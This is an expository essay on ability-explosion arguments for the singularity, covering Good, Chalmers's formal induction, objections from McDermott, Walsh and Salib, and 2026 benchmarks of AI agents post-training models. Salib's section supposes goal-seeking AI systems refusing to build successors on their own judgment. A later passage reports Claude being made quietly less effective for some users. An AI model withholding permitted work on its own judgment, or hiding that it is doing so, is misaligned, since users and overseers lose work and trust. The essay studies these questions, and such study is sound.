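# Ability-explosion arguments for the singularity and the circularity of recursive design

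## What an ability-explosion argument claims

According to an ability-explosion argument, machines will come to perform some task far better than any human being, because each machine will design a machine more able than itself. The argument descends from a better-known one about intelligence as a whole, which predicts an outcome usually called the technological singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the version about abilities most fully in 2010. Both versions start from the observation that designing machines is a kind of work. If machines become better at that work than people, they should design better machines than people could have.

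### Good's machine that designs machines

The British statistician I. J. Good published this idea in 1959. He wrote that if somebody designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, its owners could use it to design an even better one, and at this point an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good thought the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He expected the change to be abrupt because he doubted that a mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near a "critical size".

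Three years later, Good (1962) set out the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of the baby Newton for a little more money. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In a note he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had happened before in any science, which does not imply anything infinite.

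Later writers mostly quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

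The dates Good predicted for such machines have passed. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 his guess was 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century. But he argued for the explosion by reasoning that if such a machine is built, better ones will follow, and this conditional doesn't depend on when it is built.

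### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no well-behaved value, often because it grows without limit as it approaches that point. For example, the fraction 1/(10 − t) equals 0.1 when t is 0, 1 when t is 9, and 100 when t is 9.99, and it has no value when t is 10. If t is measured in years, the fraction passes every finite number before ten years are up. This kind of growth is called a *finite-time blow-up*. People often confuse it with exponential growth, but something that doubles every year becomes enormous while remaining finite on any date.

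A well-known formula of the first sort concerns human population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. Their formula put the population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Each doubling therefore took about half of the time remaining, and the population became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of day was a joke, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculated date had an error of five and a half years either way. According to Time (1960), von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. The curve fitted the past closely, but it gives more than 26 billion people for the start of 2020. The actual figure in October 2026 was about 8.3 billion,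 according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

In the debate about machines, the word "singularity" has been used more loosely. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the term in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it popular in 2005. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three senses. The loosest is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and the strictest is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers adopts a moderate sense, an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

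In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter reserves "singularity" for an infinite change in some observable quantity within a finite time, and uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise to far beyond human level. The distinction is useful because an ability could climb far above anything human and then stop for good, which would be an explosion without a mathematical singularity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, but he also spoke of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which fits only a looser sense of the word than Hutter's.

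### Why argue about an ability instead of intelligence

Calling one machine more intelligent than another assumes that intelligence exists and that amounts of it can be compared. Chalmers records several doubts about this. There may be many ways to evaluate a thinker, none of which deserves the name "intelligence" more than the rest. Or the notion may work well enough among humans but not extend to machines. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, which is the main reason for speaking of general intelligence at all, but machines need not show the same pattern. Hutter cites a collection of more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could perhaps beat any human at chess but could do nothing else. There is no agreed way to settle whether Deep Blue is more intelligent than a dog, although having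 it play a given grandmaster would easily settle which of them is better at chess.

Chalmers therefore builds a formal version of the argument on what he calls a cognitive capacity instead of on intelligence. A cognitive capacity is a specific ability that can be compared between systems, such as programming skill. Good had already defined his terms by comparing machines and people activity by activity, without an overall score, and he uses only one of these activities in his reasoning, designing machines.

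Hutter, who accepts most of Chalmers's analysis, objects that this replacement avoids the question of what intelligence is, and so gives no idea of what a society of ultraintelligent beings would be like. It also has a more practical drawback. People care about a possible explosion because they care about science, weapons, peace or happiness, and an argument about programming skill has no bearing on any of these until somebody connects them to that skill.

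### Ability, task, successor, recursion

In this argument, an *ability* is how well a system does a stated task, expressed in a way that lets us compare two systems. Typing is an ability because we can count words per minute and errors. Playing a given page of music at sight with few wrong notes also qualifies, but "being musical" is too vague.

A *well-defined task* has a rule, fixed in advance, for checking success. Examples include completing a crossword, winning at chess and proving a given mathematical statement. Organizing a good wedding is not a well-defined task, since the couple and their parents may disagree afterwards about whether the wedding was good. Hutter makes the same point with noughts and crosses. In a world where the only goal is to win that game, or at least not to lose it, nobody can dispute what playing better means.

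A *successor* is a system that an earlier system designed. A child is not its parents' successor in this sense, because they did not design it. A successor may be a separate machine or the designer itself after alterations. Good needed the second possibility to answer a difficulty raised by a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that even such a selfish machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment.

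*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. It is roughly like a machinist using a lathe to cut the parts for a more accurate lathe, then using the new lathe to make one that is more accurate still. The machinist does all the designing, however, whereas in recursive self-improvement the AI systems do some of it, and perhaps eventually all of it. Recursion alone does not guarantee an explosion, because the gains may shrink from one round to the next.

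### Abler machines, faster machines, more machines

A restaurant can improve by hiring a more skilful cook, a quicker cook, or a second cook as good as the one it has. Only the more skilful cook will add dishes to the menu that nobody in the kitchen could make before. Writers on the singularity often fail to distinguish the corresponding kinds of growth, in ability, speed and number, although the arguments for them differ.

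The argument for a speed explosion does not require machines to become more skilled. Chalmers takes it from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since marked the essay obsolete. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that human-level machines take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so in theory speed can double an unlimited number of times within four years. This is a finite-time blow-up in speed, but the later machines need not have any ideas that the first could not have reached with more time.

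Chalmers treats explosions of speed and of intelligence as logically independent, but shows that they combine well. If each generation is twice as fast as its parent and 10 per cent more intelligent, then after ten generations the machines are about 1,000 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent as at the start, with a day and a half of the four years left. On these assumptions, both quantities pass every finite level in that time. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics prevent such a series from continuing for ever.

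A rapid increase in the number of artificial AI researchers is a separate kind of growth, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion". Hutter considers a simulated society in which all new computing power goes into adding individuals. No individual becomes faster, and the intelligence of each stays within bounds. The society as a whole may produce more inventions per year, and one might perhaps regard it as a single super-organism, like an ant colony. But Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is.

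The distinctions between ability, speed and number are not always sharp. Many programs give better answers when they have more computing time, so a faster chess program may be a stronger one in timed games, and Hutter concedes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Good remarked that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. The source of an improvement still matters, because only an increase in ability is direct evidence for an explosion of ability. If a laboratory's machines solve ten times as many problems this year as last, they may be more able, or faster, or there may be ten times as many of them.

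### The bare argument, and how to question it

Without the additions about speed and numbers, the argument fits into four sentences:

1. People will build a machine that has more of a certain ability than they have themselves.
2. A machine with more of this ability can build a successor that has more of it still.
3. The same is true of that successor, and of each one after it.
4. So, unless something interrupts the process, the ability will grow far beyond human level.

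The interruption might be a war, or a decision by the people or the machines involved to stop. Anyone who wants to judge an argument of this form has five questions to put to it, best taken in this order:

1. *Which ability is supposed to grow?* A machine that plays better chess is not for that reason better at building chess machines, so the choice needs a justification.
2. *Is the ability defined in a circle?* Somebody might define it as the ability to make machines that have more of this very ability. Does such a definition pick out anything that one could recognize or measure?
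3. *Does it grow without bound?* Every machine in a series can be better than the one before while the series as a whole levels off. What would rule that out?
4. *Do real systems show it?* AI systems already help with AI research. What would one have to measure to find out whether the better ones are also better at improving their successors?
5. *Does it carry over?* If the ability in question does explode, will mathematics, medicine or anything else that people want from machines rise along with it?

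## Writing the argument out in full

The four-sentence version is vague about how much more able each successor must be than its maker and what counts as an interruption. Chalmers settles both points in two formal versions of the argument, one about intelligence and one about any ability that meets certain conditions.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The first version uses three labels. *AI* here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

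1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line of the argument also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A *defeater* is anything that keeps people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The definition has to be this narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, which nobody could deny.

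Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should produce it faster. For the second premise he relies on *extendible methods*, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is probably extendible. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent.

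The explosion itself comes in the third premise. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its maker, and let δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between them. An AIₙ₊₁ is then any system that an AIₙ creates and that exceeds its creator by at least δ. Chalmers argues by mathematical induction, which proves something for every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that it passes from each number to the next:

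- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
- If there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
- If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

The first line is true by definition. The second depends on the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose AI₁ is more intelligent than its maker by δ. The thesis implies that the best system AI₁ can design is more intelligent by δ than the best its maker could design. Its maker could design AI₁, so AI₁ can design a system more intelligent than itself by at least δ.

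The third line could fail if no number of steps of size δ would reach superintelligence. Chalmers rules this out by treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. Whether the argument works still depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If three successive machines score 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each is ten times as intelligent as its maker, and the argument works. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 2, 3 and 4, and the argument fails because the ratio between neighbours falls from 1.5 to 1.33 and keeps falling towards 1. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree reasonably well with people's intuitive judgements of intelligence.

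### The version without intelligence

The second version needs an ability G that drives the growth and an ability H that people care about. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. He defines his terms as follows.

- A *parameter* assigns a positive number to every cognitive system. It measures an ability if one system gets a higher number than another exactly when it has more of the ability.
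- *G′(x)* is the highest value of G that system x is able to give to a system it creates.
- G *strictly tracks* H in a class of systems if, for any two systems a and b in the class with G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system with 10 per cent more G then has at least 10 per cent more H.
- G *loosely tracks* H in a class if for every level y of H there is a level x of G such that all systems in the class with G above x have H above y. This must not hold merely because no system has that much G.
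- A system is *downstream* from x if a chain of creations leads from x to it, with G rising at every step.
- G is *self-amplifying* relative to x if G′(x) > G(x) and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from x.

Strict and loose tracking differ when, for example, H is the base-10 logarithm of G. A tenfold rise in G then adds only 1 to H, so G does not strictly track H. But H still exceeds any given level once G is high enough, so G loosely tracks H. The definitions also allow G to be design capacity itself, which is the case that raises the suspicion of circularity.

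Chalmers has two premises: G is self-amplifying relative to us, and G loosely tracks H downstream from us. Since self-amplification has two parts and the conclusion holds only absent defeaters, the proof draws on four assumptions. They are *takeoff* (people can build a system with more G than they have), *strict tracking* (of G′ by G), *loose tracking* (of H by G) and *no defeaters*. With AI₀ now standing for human beings, it runs:

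1. G′(AI₀) > G(AI₀). *(Takeoff)*
2. So people are able to build a system AI₁ with G(AI₁) > G(AI₀). *(Definition of G′)*
3. They build it. *(No defeaters)*
4. Let δ = G(AI₁)/G(AI₀). Then δ > 1. *(Line 2)*
5. Suppose the series has reached AIₙ, built by AIₙ₋₁, with G(AIₙ) ≥ δ × G(AIₙ₋₁). For n = 1, line 4 makes this true.
6. Then G′(AIₙ) ≥ δ × G′(AIₙ₋₁). *(Strict tracking)*
7. Since AIₙ₋₁ built AIₙ, G′(AIₙ₋₁) ≥ G(AIₙ). *(Definition of G′)*
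8. So G′(AIₙ) ≥ δ × G(AIₙ). *(Lines 6 and 7)*
9. So AIₙ is able to build an AIₙ₊₁ with G(AIₙ₊₁) ≥ δ × G(AIₙ), and it does. *(Definition of G′, no defeaters)*
10. Line 9 restates line 5 for the next generation, so the reasoning repeats, and G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀) for every n. *(Induction)*
11. Since δ > 1, G passes every finite level. *(Arithmetic)*
12. Take any level y of H. Some level x of G guarantees it, and by line 11 some AIₙ has more G than x. That system has more H than y. *(Loose tracking)*

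Chalmers's own proof is shorter and leaves line 7 to the reader. When n is 1, line 6 compares AI₁ with human beings, so the class in which strict tracking holds must include human beings. With that condition added, the proof is valid, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the four assumptions.

### A worked example

Suppose human G is 100 and people can build a system with a G of 110. Then δ is 110/100, or 1.1. The new system has 1.1 times as much G as people, so by strict tracking its G′ is at least 1.1 times theirs. Human G′ is 110, so the new system can build one with a G of 121. That system can build one with a G of 133.1, and so on.

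G more than doubles by the eighth generation and rises more than tenfold by the twenty-fifth. A hundredfold rise requires 1.1ⁿ ≥ 100, where n is the number of generations, so n must be at least log 100 / log 1.1, or about 48.3. The forty-eighth machine has a G of about 9,700 and the forty-ninth about 10,670, so the rise takes 49 generations. It would take 7 generations if δ were 2 and 463 if δ were 1.01.

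H may grow more slowly than G. Chalmers considers a case in which G must rise a thousandfold for H to rise a hundredfold, which takes 73 generations if δ is 1.1.

These figures count generations, and forty-nine generations might take a year or five centuries, depending on how long each machine needs to build the next. To conclude that superintelligence will follow "soon after" AI+, Chalmers has to add that the later systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains.

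### How much the premises can be weakened

Chalmers needs only one class of systems, perhaps those with a certain architecture, in which G strictly tracks the ability to build further systems of that class. People must be able to build the first one, but other kinds of machine need not lead to more capable ones. Strict tracking across all possible systems and all the way to infinity would be very hard to defend.

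The argument can also cover a limited number of generations. If a hundredfold rise counts as an explosion, the example requires strict tracking for only 49 generations, as G rises from 100 to about 10,000. A physical limit at a G of one million would not affect this version. Its conclusion is weaker, however, because it shows only that G rises a hundredfold and not that G passes every finite level.

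G does not have to be self-amplifying on its own. G and H may be *jointly* self-amplifying, so that high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. For example, building a better programmer might require skill at planning experiments as well as programming skill. Chalmers also allows G to track the capacity to *create* systems with H, rather than H itself, which matters for abilities that the designers lack.

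The process could start below human level if a less intelligent system could improve itself. Chalmers mentions AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines" as a theoretical example, but notes that nobody had yet implemented them.

### McDermott's objection

In his symposium paper *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, approaches a limit. Suppose the gains in the worked example halve each time. G then goes from 100 to 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, but stays below 120, though every machine is better than its maker. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) uses the same kind of series to show that a system could improve itself infinitely many times without more than doubling its intelligence.

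Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions. An AIₙ₊₁ must exceed its creator by at least δ, and δ is the same for every n. In the halving series the first step is 10 and the second only 5, so the machine at 115 is not an AI₂. McDermott's case therefore violates the premise that if there is an AIₙ there will be an AIₙ₊₁, and does not show that the conclusion could be false when the premises are true.

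This is logically correct, but it helps Chalmers little, because defining "AI₂" does not show that anybody will ever build a machine that fits the definition. As Chalmers acknowledges, the dispute moves to the premise that each system can build the next. In the version with G, the halving series violates strict tracking. The first machine has 10 per cent more G than people, but the best machine it can build, at 115, has only about 4.5 per cent more G than the best that people can build, at 110.

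The word "exponentially" also matters in McDermott's objection because gains can shrink while G still grows without limit, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If the successive gains are 10, then a half of 10, a third of 10, a quarter of 10 and so on, G eventually passes every level. At that pace, though, the number of generations needed to get from 100 to 10,000 has more than 400 digits.

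McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that he uses extendible methods only for the short step from AI to AI+. He expects more intelligent systems to find new methods for the later steps.

Chalmers supports the premise by arguing that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. He compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made, so it cannot show that proportionality survives many rounds of self-improvement. The reply is fair, and it also applies to the 49-generation version. Chalmers wrote that he had no knockdown argument, and that he was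 mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries in the symposium had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (November 2026), a research roadmap, still lists as an open question whether improvements in the ability to improve AI can compound across generations.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody that shows how much the argument depends on this premise. A superteacher would be a teacher who surpasses all existing teachers at every teaching activity. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but few people would expect the explosion. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better teachers, and suspects that the limits of the human brain would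 soon reduce the gains. Defenders of the argument about machines have to explain why designing AI is different from training teachers.

### Three groups of obstacles

Chalmers sorts the ways in which the argument can fail into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

If there is a *structural obstacle*, no interesting ability is self-amplifying. Human beings might already be near the upper limit of the ability, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop there. They might be unable to build anything above their own level, so that takeoff fails. Or the returns might diminish, as in McDermott's series.

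Some critics have tried to prove that takeoff is impossible. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) measures a system's intelligence by the computable ordinals it knows, roughly by how far it can count beyond infinity. By this measure, a designer who knew its creation's code, and knew that the creation was truthful about mathematics, would be more intelligent than the creation, so G′ would always be lower than G. But the result depends on the designer having that knowledge, which people who train a neural network normally lack. It also does not hold if two designers collaborate and neither knows the whole code. In the 2012 symposium, Selmer Bringsjord argued from computability theory that ordinary machines can never create machines of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that if human beings are ordinary machines in this sense, then mice,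 apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, which leaves plenty of room for improvement within it.

In the case of a *correlation obstacle*, G explodes but the abilities that people care about do not rise with it.

A *manifestation obstacle* leaves the abilities in place but unused. Chalmers considers these obstacles the most serious. He holds that anyone with the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances, so these defeaters are either situational or motivational.

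Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages. Most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of a resource, and a machine that has worked out a better design may still lack the chips or electricity to build it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human labour, data and several kinds of computing power as possible bottlenecks, and concludes that even fully automated AI research would not necessarily lead to an explosion. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also names chip production and the electricity grid as possible limits, though the company thinks progress is unlikely to stall.

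Chalmers concedes that the line between a blocked capacity and a missing one is blurred. If a machine has a brilliant design but no factory, one can say that its G′ is high but unused, which makes the shortage a defeater, or that its G′ is low, which makes the shortage a failure of strict tracking. The successor does not get built in either case, but a critic who counts the shortage as both a defeater and a failure of strict tracking is counting one difficulty twice.

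Motivational defeaters arise when people or machines do not want to build the next system, or actively prevent it from being built. Scientific American reports that Anthropic would like the world to have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's June 2026 documentation for two new models, which describes measures that make Claude less effective when users ask for help building frontier language models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and after criticism it agreed to make the restriction visible to users. Anthropic is deliberately withholding an existing ability, but only from some people. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's own codebase.

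Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a goal-seeking AI system would also have the same reason as people to avoid creating a more capable one. A system whose goal is to make paper clips might build a more powerful system to collect steel, and the new system might then dismantle its maker for the metal. Copying the original goal into the successor does not necessarily help, because if each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two become rivals for resources.

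Salib argues that whether a system holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger, and making a successor share its goals. He expects systems to recognize the danger early, since that takes only human-level intelligence, and to learn much later how to make successors share their goals, since people have not solved that problem. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level if the systems are free to decide. Claude's contribution to Anthropic's code does not refute this, because people still set the goals of that work, whereas Salib's argument is about systems that are free to refuse.

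A defender of the explosion can answer that one willing system is enough. Chalmers agrees, provided that the first AI+ greatly values creating more capable successors. If such a system arrives later, other AI+ systems may already be able to stop it.

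## Why the ability has to be the ability to design successors

The inductive step in Chalmers's proof concludes that a system with more G can build a system with still more G. This is false for most abilities. Suppose G is strength at chess. Google's program AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and won 28 without losing any, according to lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame. But AlphaZero produces only chess moves, not designs for chess programs, so even a version that won all 100 games could not build a successor. Increasing G leaves G′ unchanged, so strict tracking fails.

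The way AlphaZero learned is consistent with this, although each gain in chess helped produce the next. Its designers gave it the rules and had it play against itself, so it faced a stronger opponent as it improved, and it learned from its successes and failures. But people had written the learning procedure that turned those games into a stronger player, and nothing AlphaZero learned about chess could improve that procedure. Self-play can take a program far past human players without making it any better at designing programs.

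A gain in chess ability could also lead to a better program if the program's owners spent its prize money on engineers. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) includes a similar arrangement in an economic model. Gans assumes that an AI with a narrow goal, such as making paper clips, can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, such as research, because specialists do such work better. Progress then depends on how good the research AIs are, and the paper-clip AI's own skill affects only their budget.

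Speech recognition, much like chess, does not give a system the ability to design its successor. A recognizer turns recordings into text. An accurate one could produce transcripts for training a later recognizer, which would save people some typing, but the later one would also learn the mistakes in them, and somebody would still have to decide how to train it.

### Walsh's objection

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh objects that people who argue for a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence at that task. A system that uses machine learning to get better at understanding texts or proving mathematical identities can't necessarily improve its own learning algorithm.

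Walsh drew his evidence from machine learning as it stood in 2016. Learning algorithms often reached a ceiling on a particular task, and further tweaking did not help. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had brought large advances in speech recognition and computer vision, but Walsh attributed these mainly to bigger data sets and bigger networks. Better speech recognition had not improved deep learning itself. People had made all the improvements to the algorithms, and these were "hard won". Walsh saw the same pattern in humans, who find it much easier to improve at a particular task than at learning in general.

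The sentence by Chalmers that Walsh gives as an example of the confusion does not contain it. Chalmers wrote that if people produce human-level AI by machine learning, "we" will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Here people do the improving, and the claim concerns only the short step from AI to AI+. Walsh may be right that the claim is too optimistic, but that is a different complaint. His objection has more force against the proportionality thesis, where machines take over the designing. Chalmers had foreseen the objection there, and says that one way the thesis might fail is that more intelligent systems need not be better designers.

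The evidence is also narrower than the conclusion. The speech and vision systems of 2016 could not have improved deep learning however accurate they became, because they could not write code. This shows that recognizing speech is the wrong choice for G, but it is weak evidence about abilities whose products can become part of a machine.

### Proofs, programs and training methods

In one special design, Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, a better theorem prover is also a better designer of successors. The machine contains a program that searches for proofs, together with axioms describing its hardware, environment and goal. It switches to a rewritten version of itself when it finds a proof that switching now would serve the goal better than searching further. In other systems the two abilities are different, since a proof about prime numbers does not normally help anyone build a better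 prover. Even the Gödel machine can make only those changes that it can prove to be improvements. Developers of working systems have dropped the requirement of proof and test their changes statistically instead, according to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

Programming is a more promising candidate because AI systems consist partly of programs. Chalmers thinks many or most of the abilities people care about are not self-amplifying, but he finds it reasonable to suppose that better programmers can create better programmers. This would be almost obvious if people wrote AI systems line by line. But language models get most of their ability from training on data, and the code that runs the training is only one ingredient.

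In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, perform *post-training*, the later stage of training that turns a model that merely continues texts into a useful assistant. They call this work "not just a coding problem". The agent has to plan successive attempts, prepare suitable data, keep the training runs stable, test intermediate versions and keep track of everything for hours. Yu and colleagues gave agents tools and written workflows for these steps, drawn from human experience. With this help, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score for training other models rose by about 60 per cent, from 12.13 to 19.58, although it was no better at programming than before.

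Designing training methods is therefore a separate ability, and the one Walsh found only in people. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures part of it. Each agent receives a base model, which has not yet gone through post-training, and may use any data and method to improve it. The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the test or substitute another model. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the official versions trained by teams of experts.

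The gap is smaller in *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), although its figures are not directly comparable because they are for single base models. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 4.52 to 36.48 per cent, while the official version scored 44.81. On the part of the test that covers calling outside software functions, the agent's version beat the official one by 93.5 to 84.

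Walsh's remark that people make all the improvements to learning systems is out of date, now that AI systems write much of the code at leading laboratories. His distinction between being good at a task and being able to improve that ability still holds, because the change came from systems that could write programs and run experiments, not from speech recognizers getting better at recognizing speech.

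These results still fall short of the inductive step. The agents are improving models much weaker than themselves, and those models are tested on mathematics, science, programming, medicine, conversation and function calls, but not on training further models. An agent could get full marks by producing a model that is excellent at mathematics but unable to train another model, and the series would end there. For the series to continue, the agent must pass on the ability to design, so designing has to be among the things its successor is better at.

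### How Good's definition supplies the link

Good did not have to argue that his machine would be a good designer. With two steps that he left unstated and Chalmers supplies, his reasoning runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. *(Definition)*
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine far surpasses every human being at designing machines.
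4. Human beings designed this machine.
5. So it can design a machine better than itself.

If line 1 covered only chess, line 3 would not follow, because designing machines isn't part of playing chess. Anyone who argues from a single ability has to replace the first three lines with evidence that more of that ability makes a system a better designer. In Chalmers's version with G, the assumption of strict tracking replaces those lines.

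Good thought chess programs were worth writing because they shed light on artificial intelligence and were not too difficult to write. What the programmers learn may help them build something better next time, whether or not the program itself can design anything.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers Walsh with Good's argument. A superintelligent system is by definition better than people in all domains, including AI research, and it will improve intelligence further if that is possible. Yampolskiy concedes that this possibility remains speculative, so he calls Walsh's point probably the strongest objection he discusses.

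The reply works for a system that excels at everything, but not for one that excels at only some tasks, which is the kind Walsh described. It also shifts the difficulty to the premise that people will build a machine superior to themselves in all domains, including AI research. A machine could surpass people at ninety-nine activities out of a hundred and still not start an explosion if the remaining activity is designing successors.

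In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) point out that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be smart enough to do all the jobs around a house but unable to work in an AGI research laboratory. Progress would then continue as usual, because it would still depend on how fast and how deeply people can think. They argue that an explosion would start when a well-qualified AGI "turns up for work" at such a laboratory.

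Good's argument has another gap, between lines 3 and 5. Line 3 compares the machine with individual people, but no individual designs a modern computer. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, emphasizes that new machines come from a large system of tools in which human ingenuity is only one component. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chip maker Intel, which uses large teams of people and computers to design its processors. Faster processors give Intel more powerful computers, which take over more of the work on the next design. This loop has not produced an explosion, and Naam observes that Intel's growth has slowed as the company has become larger.

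A machine could therefore be a better designer than each of Intel's engineers and still design worse chips than Intel. To reach line 5, Good needs a machine that surpasses the whole organization that built it, including its tools. Giving the machine the same tools or running thousands of copies of it might help, but somebody would then have to show that the copies work together at least as well as the people did.

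### How much of itself a designer must understand

Loosemore and Goertzel set one absolute prerequisite for an explosion: an AGI must become smart enough to understand its own design. They expect a human-level AGI to be able to do this, because it will have every form of intelligence that people have, and by then at least some people will understand AGI design. In the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander set a stricter requirement, arguing that designing a system more intelligent than humans requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. If so, people could not build even the first machine in the series.

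In his reply, Chalmers pointed to methods that do not require such knowledge. People could reproduce a brain by brute force, with little theory of how it works, and develop the theory later by experimenting on the copy. Artificial evolution and machine learning might also arrive at intelligence by a route quite different from the human one. Good had made a related point in 1965. He thought designers would have to understand more about the brain or about thought, but might not need a detailed knowledge of meaning, because an artificial neural network would largely handle meaning if they chose its parameters correctly and connected it properly to its inputs and outputs.

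Experience supports Chalmers. AlphaZero's designers did not need to understand the chess that it ended up playing. The engineers who train a language model know how the training works and can test the result, but they cannot tell how the model arrives at an answer by reading its billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The agents in *PostTrainBench* likewise improve other models without having to inspect their own parameters. Loosemore and Goertzel's requirement that a system understand its own design is reasonable if it means knowing the methods by which engineers build such systems, but too strong if it means knowing how one's own thinking works.

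Yampolskiy doubts that human-level ability is enough, because programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still do not understand how it gives rise to their intelligence. He adds that nobody knows how far above human ability a machine would have to be to understand itself. The comparison is imperfect, however, because training code, unlike DNA, is written for engineers to read.

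Zhang and colleagues make a more formal case for self-knowledge. They propose that an AI system can keep improving itself without human intervention only above a threshold of *introspection*, the capacity to simulate its own operation and make targeted changes to it. They model this threshold on von Neumann's idea of a critical size above which a machine can build others at least as complex as itself, rather than only simpler ones.

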